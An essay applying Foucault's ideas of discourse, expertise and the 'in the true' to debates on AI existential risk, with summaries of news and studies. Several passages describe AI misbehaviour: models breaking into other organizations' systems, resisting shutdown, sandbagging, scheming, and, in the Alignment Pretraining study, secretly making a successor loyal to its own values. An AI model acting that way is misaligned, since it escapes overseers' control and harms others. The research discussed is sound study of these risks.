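# Foucault's Tools for Analyzing Expert Talk about AI and Existential Risk

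## What Foucault asked about experts and what AI risk experts say

Michel Foucault (1926–1984) was a French historian and philosopher whose influence extends well beyond philosophy into the humanities and social sciences (Gutting and Oksala, 2003, *Michel Foucault*). Much of his work examined how experts, including psychiatrists, doctors and criminologists, came to speak with authority about other people. Scholars and critics now apply his methods to the researchers and executives who warn that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might escape human control and cause human extinction.

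We can ask whether that warning is true, and also how it became something an expert can say with authority, so that news agencies report it and presidents have to answer it.

In 2023 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety issued a one-sentence statement that called for the world to make preventing human extinction by AI a priority, and ranked the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. According to *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026), more than 350 researchers and technology executives signed it, including the heads of two leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. As testimony that AI could kill everyone, the signatures are fairly weak unless the signers have reasons that other people can check. But someone who asks how the warning gained its authority has to explain the signatures themselves, including whom the organizers approached,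 why a chief executive's name counts, and why the organizers compared AI with nuclear war rather than with a hazard like asbestos.

Whether a warning about AI is true doesn't depend on who signs it or how many people do. The mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans. If he was right, his prediction was true decades before any chief executive signed a similar warning.

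Whether the claim of existential risk from AI is true depends on facts about machines and the people who run them. The claim has two parts, loss of control and extinction, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. Veiga adds that people had disabled some guardrails in these cases. Even so, the break-ins bear on whether AI can escape human control, though much less on whether that would lead to extinction.

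### The experts Foucault studied

Foucault chose his cases partly for convenience. In the interview *Truth and Power*, he told Alessandro Fontana and Pasquale Pasquino that the political status of science had been one of the great problems when he was a student in the early 1950s. He thought it would be impossibly difficult to explain how theoretical physics or organic chemistry depends on the political and economic structure of society. Psychiatry was easier because it was, as he put it, a "dubious" science and had obvious links to institutions, economic needs and the regulation of society. Medicine had a more solid scientific basis, but he found it deeply enmeshed in social structures too.

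AI risk research is hard to place on this scale. Some of it is close to ordinary engineering, in which a researcher gives a model a task and records what the model does. Some of it is argument about systems that nobody has built yet. Foucault's method, which he developed by studying psychiatry, will probably fit the second kind of work better than the first. A more important difference from psychiatry is that no expert on human extinction has ever had a case to examine, whereas psychiatrists had patients.

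Mark Kelly's *Michel Foucault (1926–1984)*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists Foucault's books in order. *The History of Madness* (1961) traced how European societies first shut the mad away and later turned them into medical patients. *The Birth of the Clinic* (1963) followed the rise of modern medicine around the time of the French Revolution, and *The Order of Things* (1966) examined the fields of study that came before biology, economics and linguistics. By then Foucault called his method archaeology. It describes the rules by which a field of talk forms its objects, speakers, concepts and theories. *The Archaeology of Knowledge* (1969) explained the method without adding a new historical case.

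In the 1970s Foucault turned to power. *Orders of Discourse* (Foucault, 1971), his inaugural lecture at the Collège de France, named three kinds of prohibition on speech. They govern what people may talk about, on what occasions, and who has a privileged or exclusive right to discuss a subject. He was also campaigning on behalf of prisoners in these years, and *Discipline and Punish* (1975), his book on the birth of the prison, came out of that work. Two more tools date from this decade. Genealogy is a history that traces a present idea or practice to scattered, contingent beginnings and struggles, and power-knowledge is the thesis that relations of power and bodies of knowledge make each other possible.

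Foucault developed the last of these tools in the 1980s. According to *On Problematization*, an essay on his late thought, he came to describe his approach as asking "how and why certain things (behavior, phenomena, processes) became a problem", which he called the study of problematization. In 1983 he lectured at Berkeley on parrhesia, the Greek word for frank and risky speech. In *Fearless Speech*, the published lectures, he explained that his subject was the truth-teller rather than truth itself. He asked who can speak truthfully, on which matters, with what consequences, and in what relation to power, and these questions apply almost unchanged to AI risk talk.

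This chronology is a little too neat, and Foucault kept revising it. In *Truth and Power* he asked what else but power he could have been talking about in his books on madness and medicine, though he admitted that he had scarcely used the word. Near the end of his life he said his work had always been about subjectivity, meaning how people become the kinds of persons they are. The dates show when he named each tool, though he had sometimes been using it for years by then.

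### What Foucault meant by discourse

Foucault used "discourse" to mean a body of statements together with the practices and institutions that govern what can be said in it and by whom, rather than just talk or debate, as in ordinary English. In *The Archaeology of Knowledge*, Foucault (1969) proposed a test for whether scattered statements belong together. If there is a regularity (an order or a set of correlations) in their objects, types of statement, concepts and choice of themes, they belong to what he called a discursive formation.

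Foucault's test for whether statements belong to the same discourse does not depend on whether the speakers agree. In his example from eighteenth-century economics, François Quesnay and his opponents explained the formation of value in opposite ways, but they shared a discourse because they defined coinage, explained prices and calculated labour costs in the same way. Denis Diderot and Charles Darwin both held that species evolve, but they did so within different discourses. Diderot's contemporaries had in mind a continuous chain of related species, while Darwin's had in mind separate groups of organisms interacting with an environment.

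An AI researcher who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten and a colleague who puts it near zero may well share a discourse, if they argue about the same objects and accept the same kinds of evidence. Turing in 1951 and the signers of the 2023 statement share a theme, but a historian would have to show whether they also share a discourse.

A discourse is different from a language. The Chinese leader Xi Jinping warned in July 2026 that AI must not evade human control, and he and an American executive could make that point within the same discourse even though they share no language. Counting how often the word "extinction" appears in speeches is a useful study of vocabulary, but Foucault deliberately left vocabulary out of his analysis. He treated discourses "as practices that systematically form the objects of which they speak". These practices include tests, job titles and official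 reports as well as sentences.

Ideology is harder to distinguish, because the two words are often used as synonyms. In everyday use, an ideology is a set of political beliefs, usually attributed to other people, that distorts a person's view of the facts. Some critics of AI risk talk argue in this way, criticizing beliefs and the people who hold them. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports that these critics coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of movements that they see behind the fear of extinction. The group includes transhumanism, which hopes to improve human beings through technology, and longtermism, which gives people in the far future the same moral weight as people alive today.

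Foucault was wary of the notion of ideology and gave three reasons in *Truth and Power*. People who speak of ideology always contrast it with some truth. They also assume a subject who holds the ideology. And they treat ideas as secondary to something more basic, usually the economy. He preferred to study how "effects of truth" arise within discourses that are "neither true nor false". That phrase applies to whole discourses, not to single sentences. The sentence "AI will cause human extinction by 2036" is true or false, but the body of tests, institutions and habits of argument within which someone can assert it has no truth value.

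Propaganda, finally, is a message that somebody designs to move an audience. A discourse, on Foucault's account, cannot be reduced to the will of any speaker, or to economic forces, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses. Propaganda can still draw on a discourse. If a company warned of extinction to make its product sound powerful, that would be propaganda, but it would work only on an audience that already took such warnings seriously. A student of discourse wants to explain why the audience took them seriously in the first place.

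### The argument and the people in it

AI researchers and philosophers commonly use "existential risk" to mean a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Not everyone in the debate accepts that usage. Bristow and colleagues note in their glossary that researchers on bias and discrimination also apply the word "existential" to risks that threaten the existence of particular people or communities. The choice of definition matters because the narrower one excludes those cases from the start.

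Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. This definition leaves open whose intentions count and what to do when people want incompatible things. Bristow and colleagues also object that the word can serve as a euphemism, since "misalignment" is a mild name for what happens when an automated system wrongly causes someone to lose a job.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, summarize how the two ideas connect. According to the argument, as AI systems become more capable, they will gain agency, roughly the ability to take long sequences of actions toward distant goals without supervision. Their goals will then probably conflict with human flourishing, for instance because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so very different systems would all tend to accumulate them. Proponents point to smaller failures that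 researchers have already seen in training. Sometimes the designers reward the wrong thing, and sometimes a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but departs from it elsewhere. People dispute each step of the argument.

Several groups take part in the debate about AI risk. Researchers and executives at AI companies both build the systems and warn about them, which is unusual among industries. Independent evaluators test the companies' models from outside. Philosophers supplied many of the arguments and still refine them; Kirk-Giannini, for example, has argued that advanced AI would be dangerous in its own right. Officials decide what, if anything, to require by law. Accelerationists, some of whom use the label "e/acc", want AI built faster and think calls for delay are the real mistake. Critics of present harms study how AI already harms people through biased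 decisions, surveillance or badly paid labour, and many of them think talk of extinction distracts from these harms.

The last group and the alignment researchers clashed openly in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a letter asking all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It drew over 30,000 signatures and sharp replies from researchers who thought it gave speculative dangers too much attention. Bristow and colleagues still think the picture of two camps is a caricature. They think one root disagreement is about probability. Alignment researchers mostly expect that people will eventually be able to build AI agents they cannot control, while their critics consider this negligibly likely in the foreseeable future. The two sides often agree that regulation is needed.

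Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the boundaries of a discipline help determine which researchers count as its experts and who joins political conversations about it. Most people in AI safety would say that their field exists to reduce harm from AI, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that in practice people in the field often treat work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal. This is close to Foucault's point about the privileged right to speak. Unlike Foucault, however, the two philosophers recommend that these conversations include both the researchers who do this work and those the field treats as central.

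By late 2026 the dispute was front-page news. In September Amodei called for the industry to slow down and said that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year. Days earlier Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Amodei's company, had announced his resignation and put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at 10%. *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026) reported the same time frame from others in the industry. *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the argument over plausibility heated up after several executives endorsed a slowdown. President Trump played down the need for his administration to check AI development. In November *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who saw the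 gap between AI's power and human control widening dangerously fast. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 independent experts helped to guide, had called the likelihood, nature and timing of a loss of control "unusually ambiguous". Veiga said more bluntly that "no one knows" how reasonable the fears are.

### What to ask of each tool

Explaining how the warning about AI gained authority does not refute it, and Foucault did not promise that such an explanation would. In *The Archaeology of Knowledge*, he said he had no proof that his descriptions could account for whether a body of statements was scientific. He also said that in studying psychiatry he was "not trying to find out who was mad", though he allowed that someone else might write that history.

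It helps to ask what each tool describes, what it explains, and what verdict, if any, it supports on the claim itself. One example is the privileged right to speak, applied to Coxon's 10%. The tool describes how the figure reached the public, as the estimate of an Anthropic researcher who was resigning. It also suggests an explanation, that the number carried weight because of his position. This is plausible but not yet established, and testing it would require comparing how reporters treat the same estimate from someone without such a job. The tool doesn't support a verdict on the estimate, because nothing about Coxon's position makes 10% too high or too low. It does support a smaller conclusion. If reporters choose estimates by the speaker's employer, the figures that reach the public are a skewed sample, and how often readers hear a number is not a reliable sign of how many experts believe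 it.

The same questions apply to the critics. Bristow and colleagues list ways that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies: it makes their products seem powerful, attracts staff and investors, and can steer regulation away from harms that already exist. Those benefits may well be real, but a critic who uses them to explain the talk would have to show that companies warn because of them. The critic would also have to explain why Turing, who had no AI company to promote, gave such warnings. The benefits also aren't evidence against the danger. Some of the critics accept this, since they ask alignment researchers to acknowledge that such talk helps the companies whether or not the concern behind it is valid.

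## How a way of speaking forms its objects

Foucault's claim that discourses form the objects they speak of is more limited than it first sounds. He did not mean that talking about a danger creates it. Understanding the claim requires working through the concepts in *The Archaeology of Knowledge*, beginning with its smallest unit, the statement.

### Statements and what groups them

For Foucault, a statement is something that somebody actually said or wrote, considered as an event. The rules of English allow endlessly many sentences, but a discourse contains only the finite number of statements that people have made. He asked why each statement appeared rather than some other, and he did not look for a hidden meaning behind it.

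In *Michel Foucault: Beyond Structuralism and Hermeneutics* (1982), Hubert Dreyfus and Paul Rabinow, who discussed their interpretation with Foucault himself, explain that he was interested only in what they call serious speech acts. These are utterances that have passed some institution's test and that people therefore treat as knowledge. "It is going to rain" is small talk between neighbours, but it becomes a serious speech act when a spokesman for the National Weather Service says it on the basis of a meteorological theory. Likewise, a customer who types "the model lied" is only complaining, but the same sentence becomes a serious speech act when an evaluator reports it as a finding, along with the test procedure.

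Foucault then needed to say what makes thousands of such statements into one discourse, such as medicine or economics. He tried four answers and gave up each one. A shared object failed because the madman of seventeenth-century medical books was not the madman of police orders, and the illnesses changed again between Philippe Pinel, around 1800, and Eugen Bleuler a century later. A shared style failed because nineteenth-century medicine, which had first looked to him like a body of careful descriptions, consisted just as much of hypotheses, ethical choices, hospital regulations and statistics. A fixed stock of concepts failed for the study of grammar because eighteenth-century grammarians brought in ideas that contradicted the older ones. Shared themes also failed, as the case of Diderot and Darwin showed.

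Foucault kept the four headings of objects, ways of speaking, concepts and theories, but changed what he looked for under them. Under the first, he looked for the rules by which different objects appear and replace each other, rather than for one constant object. He did the same for the other three. He called these rules the rules of formation and defined them as the conditions under which the elements of a discourse exist, coexist, change and disappear. They are meant to explain the regularity by which he recognized a discursive formation.

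AI risk talk offers material under every heading. Misalignment, for example, is one of its objects.

Rules for speaking positions determine who can make a statement, from which institution and with what instruments. The doctor's position changed during the nineteenth century as microscopes, laboratory tests and files replaced some of the doctor's direct observation. An evaluator who has run tests on a model speaks from a different position than a philosopher or a resigning employee, even when all three say the same sentence.

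Concepts in one discourse need not fit together. AI researchers speak of both sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, and scheming. A researcher can identify sycophancy from a pattern in the model's answers alone, but identifying scheming requires the researcher to attribute to the model a goal and a plan to hide it. Many people accept one concept and reject the other, yet both belong to the same discourse.

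The last heading, theoretical strategies, covers the points where a discourse leaves room for opposed theories. On one theory of misaligned behaviour, almost any goal gives a system a reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown. On another, models imitate the AI characters in the text they learned from. Researchers can test both theories on the same behaviours, but the two lead to different remedies. Foucault developed this heading least. As Dreyfus and Rabinow point out, he admitted that in his earlier books he had done little more than locate such choices between theories.

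### From madness to misalignment

Foucault explained the formation of objects in most detail, using nineteenth-century psychiatry as his example. A historian starts with the surfaces of emergence, the settings in which something first stands out as a deviation. For mental illness, these included the family, the workplace and the religious community. Each had its norms, a margin of tolerance, and a threshold beyond which people wanted a person excluded. In the nineteenth century, sexuality, art and criminal punishment also became surfaces of emergence. Madness had earlier been an excuse for a crime, but now doctors could study criminality itself as a form of deviance.

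Authorities of delimitation are the bodies that can declare something a case. Medicine became the main authority for madness, though courts, churches and literary critics also helped decide what counted. Grids of specification are the systems those authorities use to sort cases into kinds. Psychiatrists divided madness according to the faculties of the soul, the organs of the body, the patient's life history, or links between nerves and mind.

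Foucault warned that such a list explains very little, since families did not simply hand over ready-made patients. The relations between the items matter more. For example, a psychiatrist accepted the court's definition of a crime but reserved the right to say what caused it and how responsible the criminal was. Answers from police interrogations and medical questionnaires began to go into the same file. Through such connections, "the criminal" became something a doctor could be an expert on.

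An archaeologist of misalignment could start with the settings where it shows up. In training, a designer may notice that a system earns its reward without doing the task. Misalignment also shows up in tests before release and in ordinary use. Thresholds of tolerance differ a good deal here. Many users put up with a chatbot that flatters them, but nobody puts up with one that breaks into another company's servers. Fiction and philosophy are another setting, one for which psychiatry had no close counterpart. Novelists and philosophers described AI that deceives its makers long before anyone had a system to test, so part of the object took shape before there were cases.

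The authority to declare a case is less settled here than it was for madness. Developers declare cases through their own safety frameworks, and outside evaluators and academic groups declare them too. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) mentions that Google DeepMind added resistance to shutdown to its framework in 2025, and that one news report on the change was headlined "AI gone rogue". The company made resistance to shutdown something its staff should look for, and the newsroom gave it a more alarming name.

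However, the definition of alignment gives developers an advantage. If a system is misaligned when it departs from what its designers or users intend, the designers know best what they intended, and they can revise their stated intentions. Nineteenth-century courts and doctors divided the work of judgment between them, but a single AI company can write the specification, build the model, run the test and announce the result.

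Because people had disabled some guardrails, an investigator could classify the break-ins of July 2026 as a case of misalignment, poor security or human error. The classification doesn't change what happened, but it affects who gets blamed and what people try to fix.

Researchers at nonprofit-style organizations and universities commonly test for five kinds of behavior: sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), deception, goal preservation, sycophancy and power seeking. One could instead sort by cause, separating systems that learned the wrong goal from systems whose designers rewarded the wrong thing. Any such scheme leaves something out. *The Conscience Fallacy* cites Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star's long-standing finding in the sociology of science that classification systems encode their builders' choices and exclusions. An automated system that wrongly deprives someone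 of a job fits badly into the list of five behaviors, and a researcher who works from that list may well never look for such a case.

None of this describes the inside of a model. Foucault says the relations that let an object appear "are not present in the object". An archaeologist could trace every step by which misalignment entered safety frameworks without learning whether a particular model is misaligned.

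### Creating a thing, a category or a change

It remains unclear how strongly to read "form". Foucault wrote that mental illness "was constituted by all that was said" about it, which suggests that there was no illness until people spoke. But he did not rule out a history of madness itself. In *Keeping It Implicit*, a defence of archaeology, Tiisala (2015) notes that Foucault consistently separated objects of discourse (*objets*) from things (*choses*) and excluded things from his study. If Tiisala is right, a discourse creates a category under which people can examine, compare and argue about something, and what was there beforehand is a separate question.

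Readers have also taken the claim in two stronger senses, that discourse creates the thing itself and that classifying a thing changes it. The philosopher Ian Hacking, who drew heavily on Foucault, made distinctions that help to decide when each is plausible. In *The Social Construction of What?*, Hacking (1999) insisted on separating ideas from objects. He wrote that child abuse is real and that people constructed the idea of it.

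He also divided classifications into indifferent and interactive kinds. "Quark" is an indifferent kind because calling something a quark makes no difference to it. Plutonium is indifferent too. People manufacture nearly all of it and it can kill them, but it does not respond to being called plutonium. "Hyperactive child" is an interactive kind. Schools once put such children in rooms with bare walls and curtained windows, under a teacher in a plain black dress, and the children changed in response to the whole arrangement, whether or not they ever heard the word "hyperactive".

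When the people in a category change, experts may have to revise the category, and Hacking called this a looping effect. He conjectured that this happened with schizophrenia. Bleuler paid little attention to his patients' hallucinations, so patients felt free to report them. Just before the Second World War, Kurt Schneider found hallucinations so common that he put hearing voices at the top of his list of symptoms. Later, when nobody wanted the diagnosis, hallucinations lost their central place in the manuals. A disorder can have a fixed biological cause even if the diagnosis changes the people who receive it, so Hacking did not conclude that schizophrenia is unreal.

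Given these distinctions, the claim that discourse creates the thing itself holds only for things that exist by declaration. A model's official risk level is one of these, because it consists only of a framework and a decision made under it. But a model can tend to deceive users without anyone declaring that it does. The claim that discourse creates categories is true almost everywhere, which makes it weak. Physicists had to form the category "quark" too, so a critic who hopes to discredit misalignment by showing that people formed the category would also have to discredit quarks.

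The remaining claim, that classifying AI systems changes them, requires them to belong to an interactive kind. In 1999, Hacking probably wouldn't have agreed that they do. The anthropologist Mary Douglas had pointed out to him that microbes adapt to the drugs people use against them, and he answered that they do so without being aware of what people are doing. He thought machines might one day require a rethink, but he did not develop the idea.

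Khalidi (2009), in *Interactive Kinds*, argues that Hacking had no good reason to require awareness. People classified some wolves as tame and bred from them, which over generations produced dogs, and people then needed new categories such as "golden retriever". This is a full looping effect, though no wolf had to understand the word "tame". Hacking himself allowed that refugees or autistic children can change through the treatment that a label brings, without knowing the label. Tsou (2025) also doubts that looping effects distinguish the classifications of the human sciences from those of the natural sciences. Khalidi seems to have the better argument, and if so, we can ask whether talk about AI models changes them without first settling whether they are aware of anything.

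Khalidi also distinguishes self-fulfilling classifications from self-defeating ones. A warning that AI will escape control would be self-defeating if it made developers careful enough to prevent the escape, and self-fulfilling if models trained on it learned to behave as it describes.

### Training models on stories about misaligned AI

Researchers can test that last possibility, because a language model learns from text and they can choose the text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared models trained on different amounts and kinds of text about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from the web.

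The researchers trained one model on the ordinary mixture of text. For another, they used a blocklist to remove documents about AI, roughly 9% of the main training text. They trained two more on the ordinary mixture plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that other AI models had written for the purpose. These documents imitated news articles, research papers, lectures and science fiction. In one set, the AI characters took a misaligned action in a high-stakes situation, and in the other they took the aligned one.

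The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions, and counted how often a model chose the misaligned one. In one scenario the model is designing its own successor. It can make the successor follow the developers' official specification, or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503, which came from textbooks, tested whether any effect extended to situations the documents didn't cover.

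| What the model read | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

In the bottom row, documents about well-behaved AI cut misaligned choices by 36 percentage points, and the effect extended to situations the documents had not covered.

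The evidence that warnings do harm is much weaker. Adding documents about misaligned AI raised the score by six points on matching scenarios and not at all on the textbook ones. A model that picked between the two actions at random would score 50%, so a score of 51% could come from a model with no tendency toward either action. Removing discussion of AI lowered the scores, but the blocklist caught nearly everything about AI, along with hostile fictional machines such as HAL 9000, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of removing expert warnings.

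The increase also did not last through post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw model into an assistant. Afterward, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained on ordinary text, though Tice and colleagues did get a lasting increase when they added such documents only late in the earlier training. The benefit of documents about aligned AI was more durable. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action 9% of the time after post-training, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

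The experiment doesn't support the idea that experts should stop writing about misaligned AI in places where models might be trained on it. Many of the aligned documents show an AI considering the misaligned action and rejecting it, so the best-behaved model was trained on a good deal of text about misbehaviour. It behaved far better than the model trained on almost no text about AI.

The study has limits, most of which its authors state. A model's choice between two written options shows how it expects an AI assistant to behave, which may differ from what it would do with real tools over a long task. The models were much less capable than the leading ones. The researchers could not afford to repeat each training run from a different random start, and their post-training was simpler than what the big companies use.

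Even so, this is unusually direct evidence that talk about a kind of thing can change things of that kind. In an earlier essay, which Khalidi quotes, Hacking wrote of tuberculosis that "it is the vaccine that kills, not our words". But a language model is trained on words, so they can change it directly.

But the experiment supports only part of what Foucault claimed. The researchers varied what the documents said about AI but held the category of misalignment fixed, because they needed a settled list of misaligned actions to score the models. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the test questions from podcasts, blog posts and textbooks on AI safety, so the category came from the discourse and was in place before training began. Foucault asked how such a category arises and who gets to apply it, and adding documents to a training set does not test either question. The study also covers only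 the first half of a loop, in which talk about AI changes the models. In the second half, researchers would revise their idea of misalignment because the models had changed. And the model trained on almost no text about AI still chose the misaligned action in 31% and 22% of cases, which suggests that talk of misalignment is not the only source of the behaviour.

One detail does fit Foucault rather well. The model trained on documents about aligned AI got slightly worse during post-training. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between their documents, which dealt with deception and power seeking, and the standard post-training safety data, which dealt mainly with users who ask for toxic or dangerous material. If they are right, a grid of specification affected the model. Somebody had sorted AI dangers into loss of control and misuse, and the people who assembled the safety data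 had mainly covered misuse.

### Whether rules of discourse can cause anything

So particular texts can have effects, but it is harder to see how the rules of a discourse could. Dreyfus and Rabinow thought archaeology failed on this point.

Suppose a historian finds that every accepted report of misalignment names a behaviour, describes a test and compares the model with another one. Describing such a regularity is straightforward, but Foucault intended his rules as more than descriptions. He called them conditions of existence, and he wrote that even the most banal statement puts a whole set of them into operation. Dreyfus and Rabinow asked how rules could operate this way. Speakers don't consciously follow them, because Foucault denied that the rules were in their minds. The rules can't be wired into the brain either, as the linguist Noam Chomsky held that grammar is, because they change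 from one period to the next and the laws governing brains do not.

A rule could get its force from training, habit and social pressure. Dreyfus and Rabinow favoured this explanation, but they thought Foucault had ruled it out in 1969 by treating discourse as independent of other practices and even as what organizes them. They concluded that this left him with "the strange notion of regularities which regulate themselves". It is like writing down the grammar of a village dialect and then claiming that the grammar book had made the villagers talk that way. When they talked to Foucault, he did not deny that his work in the mid-1960s had drifted toward an almost exclusive concern with language.

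The best reply comes from Tiisala, who grants that this objection persuaded many readers to dismiss archaeology. He argues that Dreyfus and Rabinow offer a false choice between rules that people knowingly follow and mere patterns in what they do. His argument goes back to Immanuel Kant. To apply a rule, a person must judge whether the case falls under it. If that judgment needed a further rule, applying that rule would need another, without end. At some point people must be able to apply a rule without relying on another, a skill they have learned from others. A fluent speaker of English rejects "she have went" at once, and often can't say why. The speaker has never put the norm behind that reaction into words, yet it guides what the speaker says, and it is more than a pattern because people can get it wrong.

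Tiisala supports this with the manuscript of *The Archaeology of Knowledge*. In the draft, Foucault still described the underlying system as a network of assertions, but in the published book he said that no single statement formulates the rules. This looks like a deliberate move toward rules that exist only in practice.

The reply seems to answer the charge of incoherence. It also brings Foucault close to the position that Dreyfus and Rabinow recommended to him, since a norm that people absorb through training gets its force from a social practice. Tiisala finds it ironic that they fault Foucault for abandoning an approach that, on Tiisala's reading, he held.

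He has not shown, though, that any particular regularity a historian finds in documents is a norm of this kind. The natural evidence for that is how people react to deviations. If reviewers send back a report of misalignment because it has no comparison model, and the author accepts the criticism, the field has a norm requiring one. If reviewers would have accepted the report without one, and most researchers include a comparison only because their software produces it automatically, the historian has found a habit that the software explains.

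## How AI risk arguments came to be admitted as serious claims

A field's norms show most clearly in what its members reject. For decades most AI researchers dismissed the argument that machines might take control, usually without trying to refute it. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics thought the people who made this argument were "very fringe". Yet by 2025, according to Silva's count in *Whose Safety?* (2026), AI safety research made up 6.4% of the papers accepted by ten leading conferences.

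### How societies control what people say

In *The Order of Discourse*, another translation of his inaugural lecture, Foucault (1970) proposed that every society has procedures for controlling speech. Some of these act from outside, by excluding speech. The most familiar are prohibitions on topics, occasions and speakers, but Foucault added the division between reason and madness. In medieval Europe, a madman's word was worthless as evidence in court, though people sometimes believed he saw a hidden truth. Foucault said that no doctor before the end of the eighteenth century thought to find out what such people were saying, or why.

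Foucault also counted the will to truth as a form of exclusion. He admitted that this was risky, because within a science the line between true and false is neither arbitrary nor violent. But what people demand of a true statement has changed. For the Greek poets of the sixth century BC, speech was true if the right person pronounced it with the right ritual. A century later, its truth depended on its content. In early modern England, investigators began to want objects they could observe, measure and classify, and Foucault thought this demand came before any particular results. Schools, libraries and laboratories keep such demands in force, and other institutions borrow authority from them. For instance, people came to justify criminal law through psychology and psychiatry.

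Other procedures work inside a discourse. In commentary, people keep returning to certain texts, such as scripture or statutes, and may say new things as long as they are explaining the old text. The author's name is another control. In the Middle Ages, a scientific claim drew part of its credit from its author's name, but since the seventeenth century the name has mattered less and less in science and more and more in literature. Disciplines such as botany and medicine also control speech by setting conditions that a claim must meet before anyone will assess it.

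Foucault's remaining procedures limit who may speak. Ritual fixes the qualifications and gestures that a speaker needs, as in a court or a church. A "society of discourse" keeps knowledge moving inside a closed group. His ancient example was the rhapsodists, reciters who guarded their poems through long training in memorization. Unlike a society of discourse, a doctrine is open to anyone who accepts its truths, but it binds speakers to what they say. Someone who says the wrong thing becomes a heretic, and listeners take what a person says as a sign of class, nationality or interest. Finally, education gives some social groups more access than others to ways of speaking. Foucault conceded that separating these four procedures was very abstract, because in practice they usually work together.

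### Mendel and Schleiden

A discipline's conditions for admitting a claim differ from a test of truth. Botany has always included errors and left out some truths about plants. From the end of the seventeenth century, a botanical claim had to concern a plant's visible structure, its resemblances to other plants or the movement of its fluids, and claims about what the plant symbolized no longer counted. Nineteenth-century doctors stopped accepting talk of overheated liquids and dried-out solids, but they accepted irritation and inflammation, which Foucault considered equally metaphorical. A claim also had to fit a theoretical horizon. Scholars could respectably search for humanity's first language in the eighteenth century, but a linguist who did so in the late nineteenth sounded like a dreamer.

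For Foucault, a claim has to be "in the true" before anyone can call it true or false. He took the phrase from Georges Canguilhem, a historian of science. His main example is Gregor Mendel, whose experiments on peas founded genetics. Foucault argued that nineteenth-century biologists failed to see that Mendel was right because he was talking about something their biology did not contain. Mendel "spoke the truth" but was not "within the true" of the biology of his time. He detached the hereditary trait from the species and from the sex that transmits it, and followed it statistically through an open-ended series of generations. Charles Naudin had already proposed that hereditary traits are discrete, and biologists could accommodate that, at least as a puzzle, but Mendel's trait required new concepts and a new theory.

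About thirty years earlier, the botanist Matthias Schleiden had denied that plants reproduce sexually, which Foucault called a "disciplined error". Schleiden was wrong, but he was talking about objects that other botanists recognized and he argued by their rules, so they could take up his claim and show where it failed.

A more ordinary explanation for Mendel's neglect is that he published in the journal of a local natural history society, and many biologists may never have read him. To show that the rules of biology excluded him, a historian needs to find biologists who read the paper and could not make sense of it. The distinction between being true and being "in the true" would hold even if Mendel were a poor example of it.

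It follows that a claim's admission to or exclusion from a discipline does not show whether it is true. Biologists ignored Mendel, who turned out to be right, but most of the others they ignored were probably wrong and have been forgotten. Comparing a neglected argument about AI with Mendel's work on peas therefore gives no reason to believe it. How much exclusion counts against a claim depends on how good the discipline is at judging claims of that kind, and in 2010 no discipline had any record of judging predictions about superhuman machines.

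### From Good's machine to five research problems

Respected scientists made early versions of the argument. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, lists Turing's 1951 prediction and a 1959 passage in which the British mathematician I. J. Good described a machine designing a better machine. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, recounts that Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 of a catastrophe in which machines come to dominate people. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design even better ones. The paper came out in *Advances in Computers* while Good held research posts at an Oxford college and a computer laboratory, according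 to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*.

Good's paper later became an object of commentary in Foucault's sense. Writers on the future of AI keep quoting his line that the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make. An article in Gizmodo notes that they nearly always omit his condition that the machine be obedient enough to explain how to control it. They also omit the paper's first sentence, which says that human survival depends on building the machine early. Readers who know only the famous line miss that Good wanted the machine built and saw the problem of controlling it.

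In the 2000s, people argued about AI risk mostly outside universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000 and later LessWrong, an online forum about rationality where much of the discussion took place. In a 2003 paper, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that sacrifices everything else to its goal of making paperclips. Machine-learning researchers of that time could do very little with such an argument, because it concerned systems that nobody had built and no experiment would have counted for or against it.

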